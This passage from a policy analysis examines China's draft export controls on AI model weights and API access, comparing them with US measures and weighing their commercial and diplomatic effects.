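The commerce ministry's main stated reason is safety. It warned that terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. It also said that other major economies control such technologies, that it revises the catalogue routinely, and that the changes do not target any country.

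The worry about cyberattacks is credible. AsiaOne reported that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. But the API exemption fits this concern poorly, because a foreign criminal can misuse a restricted Chinese model through the API without holding its weights. The export rules would not prevent this, so the developer would have to stop it through its own safeguards.

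Yuyuan Tantian adds two reasons that the ministry left out, writing that regulators need to stop core technology from leaking out under cover of commercial cooperation and that China can use its own system to influence international rules. These reasons explain the draft better than the ministry's do. Copying a model from its weights is much easier than copying it from its answers, so a government that wants to protect technology would control installation more tightly than API access. However, Chinese developers have benefited from distilling American models through APIs, and the draft would leave foreign laboratories free to try the same with Chinese models.

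The draft protects most of the ways developers earn foreign revenue. They can keep selling API access without a licence and can attract new customers by publishing weights. AsiaOne suggested that this would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing watched transfers more closely. China Money Network reported that Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, said an export control is not an export ban in most cases.

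Critics of tighter controls fear that Beijing will damage its most successful way of exporting AI. Foreign developers chose Chinese models because they were cheap and came with few conditions. Tencent had already found that a country clause discouraged them. Open weights also help China cope with American chip controls, according to Jamestown. This is presumably partly because foreign users run the models on their own chips, so a Chinese developer that is short of chips can still reach them. A limit on publishing weights would take away that advantage.

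Beijing also has domestic reasons to keep models open. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes China's approach to general AI as focused on practical goals such as raising manufacturing productivity, with models adapted to particular industries. Open models make this adaptation cheaper for Chinese factories.

The draft as published would probably do little damage to this strategy. Uncertainty may do more harm, because a company in Jakarta or San Francisco must now consider whether the next Qwen or Kimi model will get its automatic licence. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, warned that the proposals could affect their access to key technologies. If the House chairs also succeeded, American companies would face pressure from both governments to stop using Chinese models, though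 for opposite reasons.

### A public list and a private letter

The draft from China's commerce ministry would require a license to transfer the technology itself but would exempt remote use. The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026, by contrast, restricted remote use of two models. The Chinese draft is closer to the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered weights but not API access.

The two governments also followed different procedures. Lutnick sent Anthropic a confidential letter that took effect the same evening. The Chinese ministries consulted companies for months, published a list of technologies and allowed a month for comments. Chinese developers can check their models against the list before deciding how to sell them, whereas Anthropic could not have known before June 12 that Fable 5 would need a licence. Yuyuan Tantian drew a similar contrast, criticising the United States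 for sorting countries into groups and Dario Amodei for proposing that a coalition of democracies control the AI supply chain.

China can still favour some countries under its list. The ministry promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed, when those members work together on training, shared technology or rules. The ministry will also know the destination of every registered export, and it could use its discretion over ordinary licences to favour friendly governments.

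Beijing also acts by means other than public rules. It stopped the Manus deal with an order about one company, and it reportedly discussed limits on foreign access in private meetings. The ministry's power to require registration by notice could work much like an American is-informed letter, although registering is less of a burden than obtaining a licence. A Chinese developer that received such a notice would have less chance than Anthropic of challenging it in court.

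The public list can still provoke other governments. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said the proposals showed how fragile the US-China trade truce was and warned that Washington might respond with its own restrictions, according to China Money Network. The United States could do so through the Affiliates Rule, whose suspension ends on January 10, 2027.
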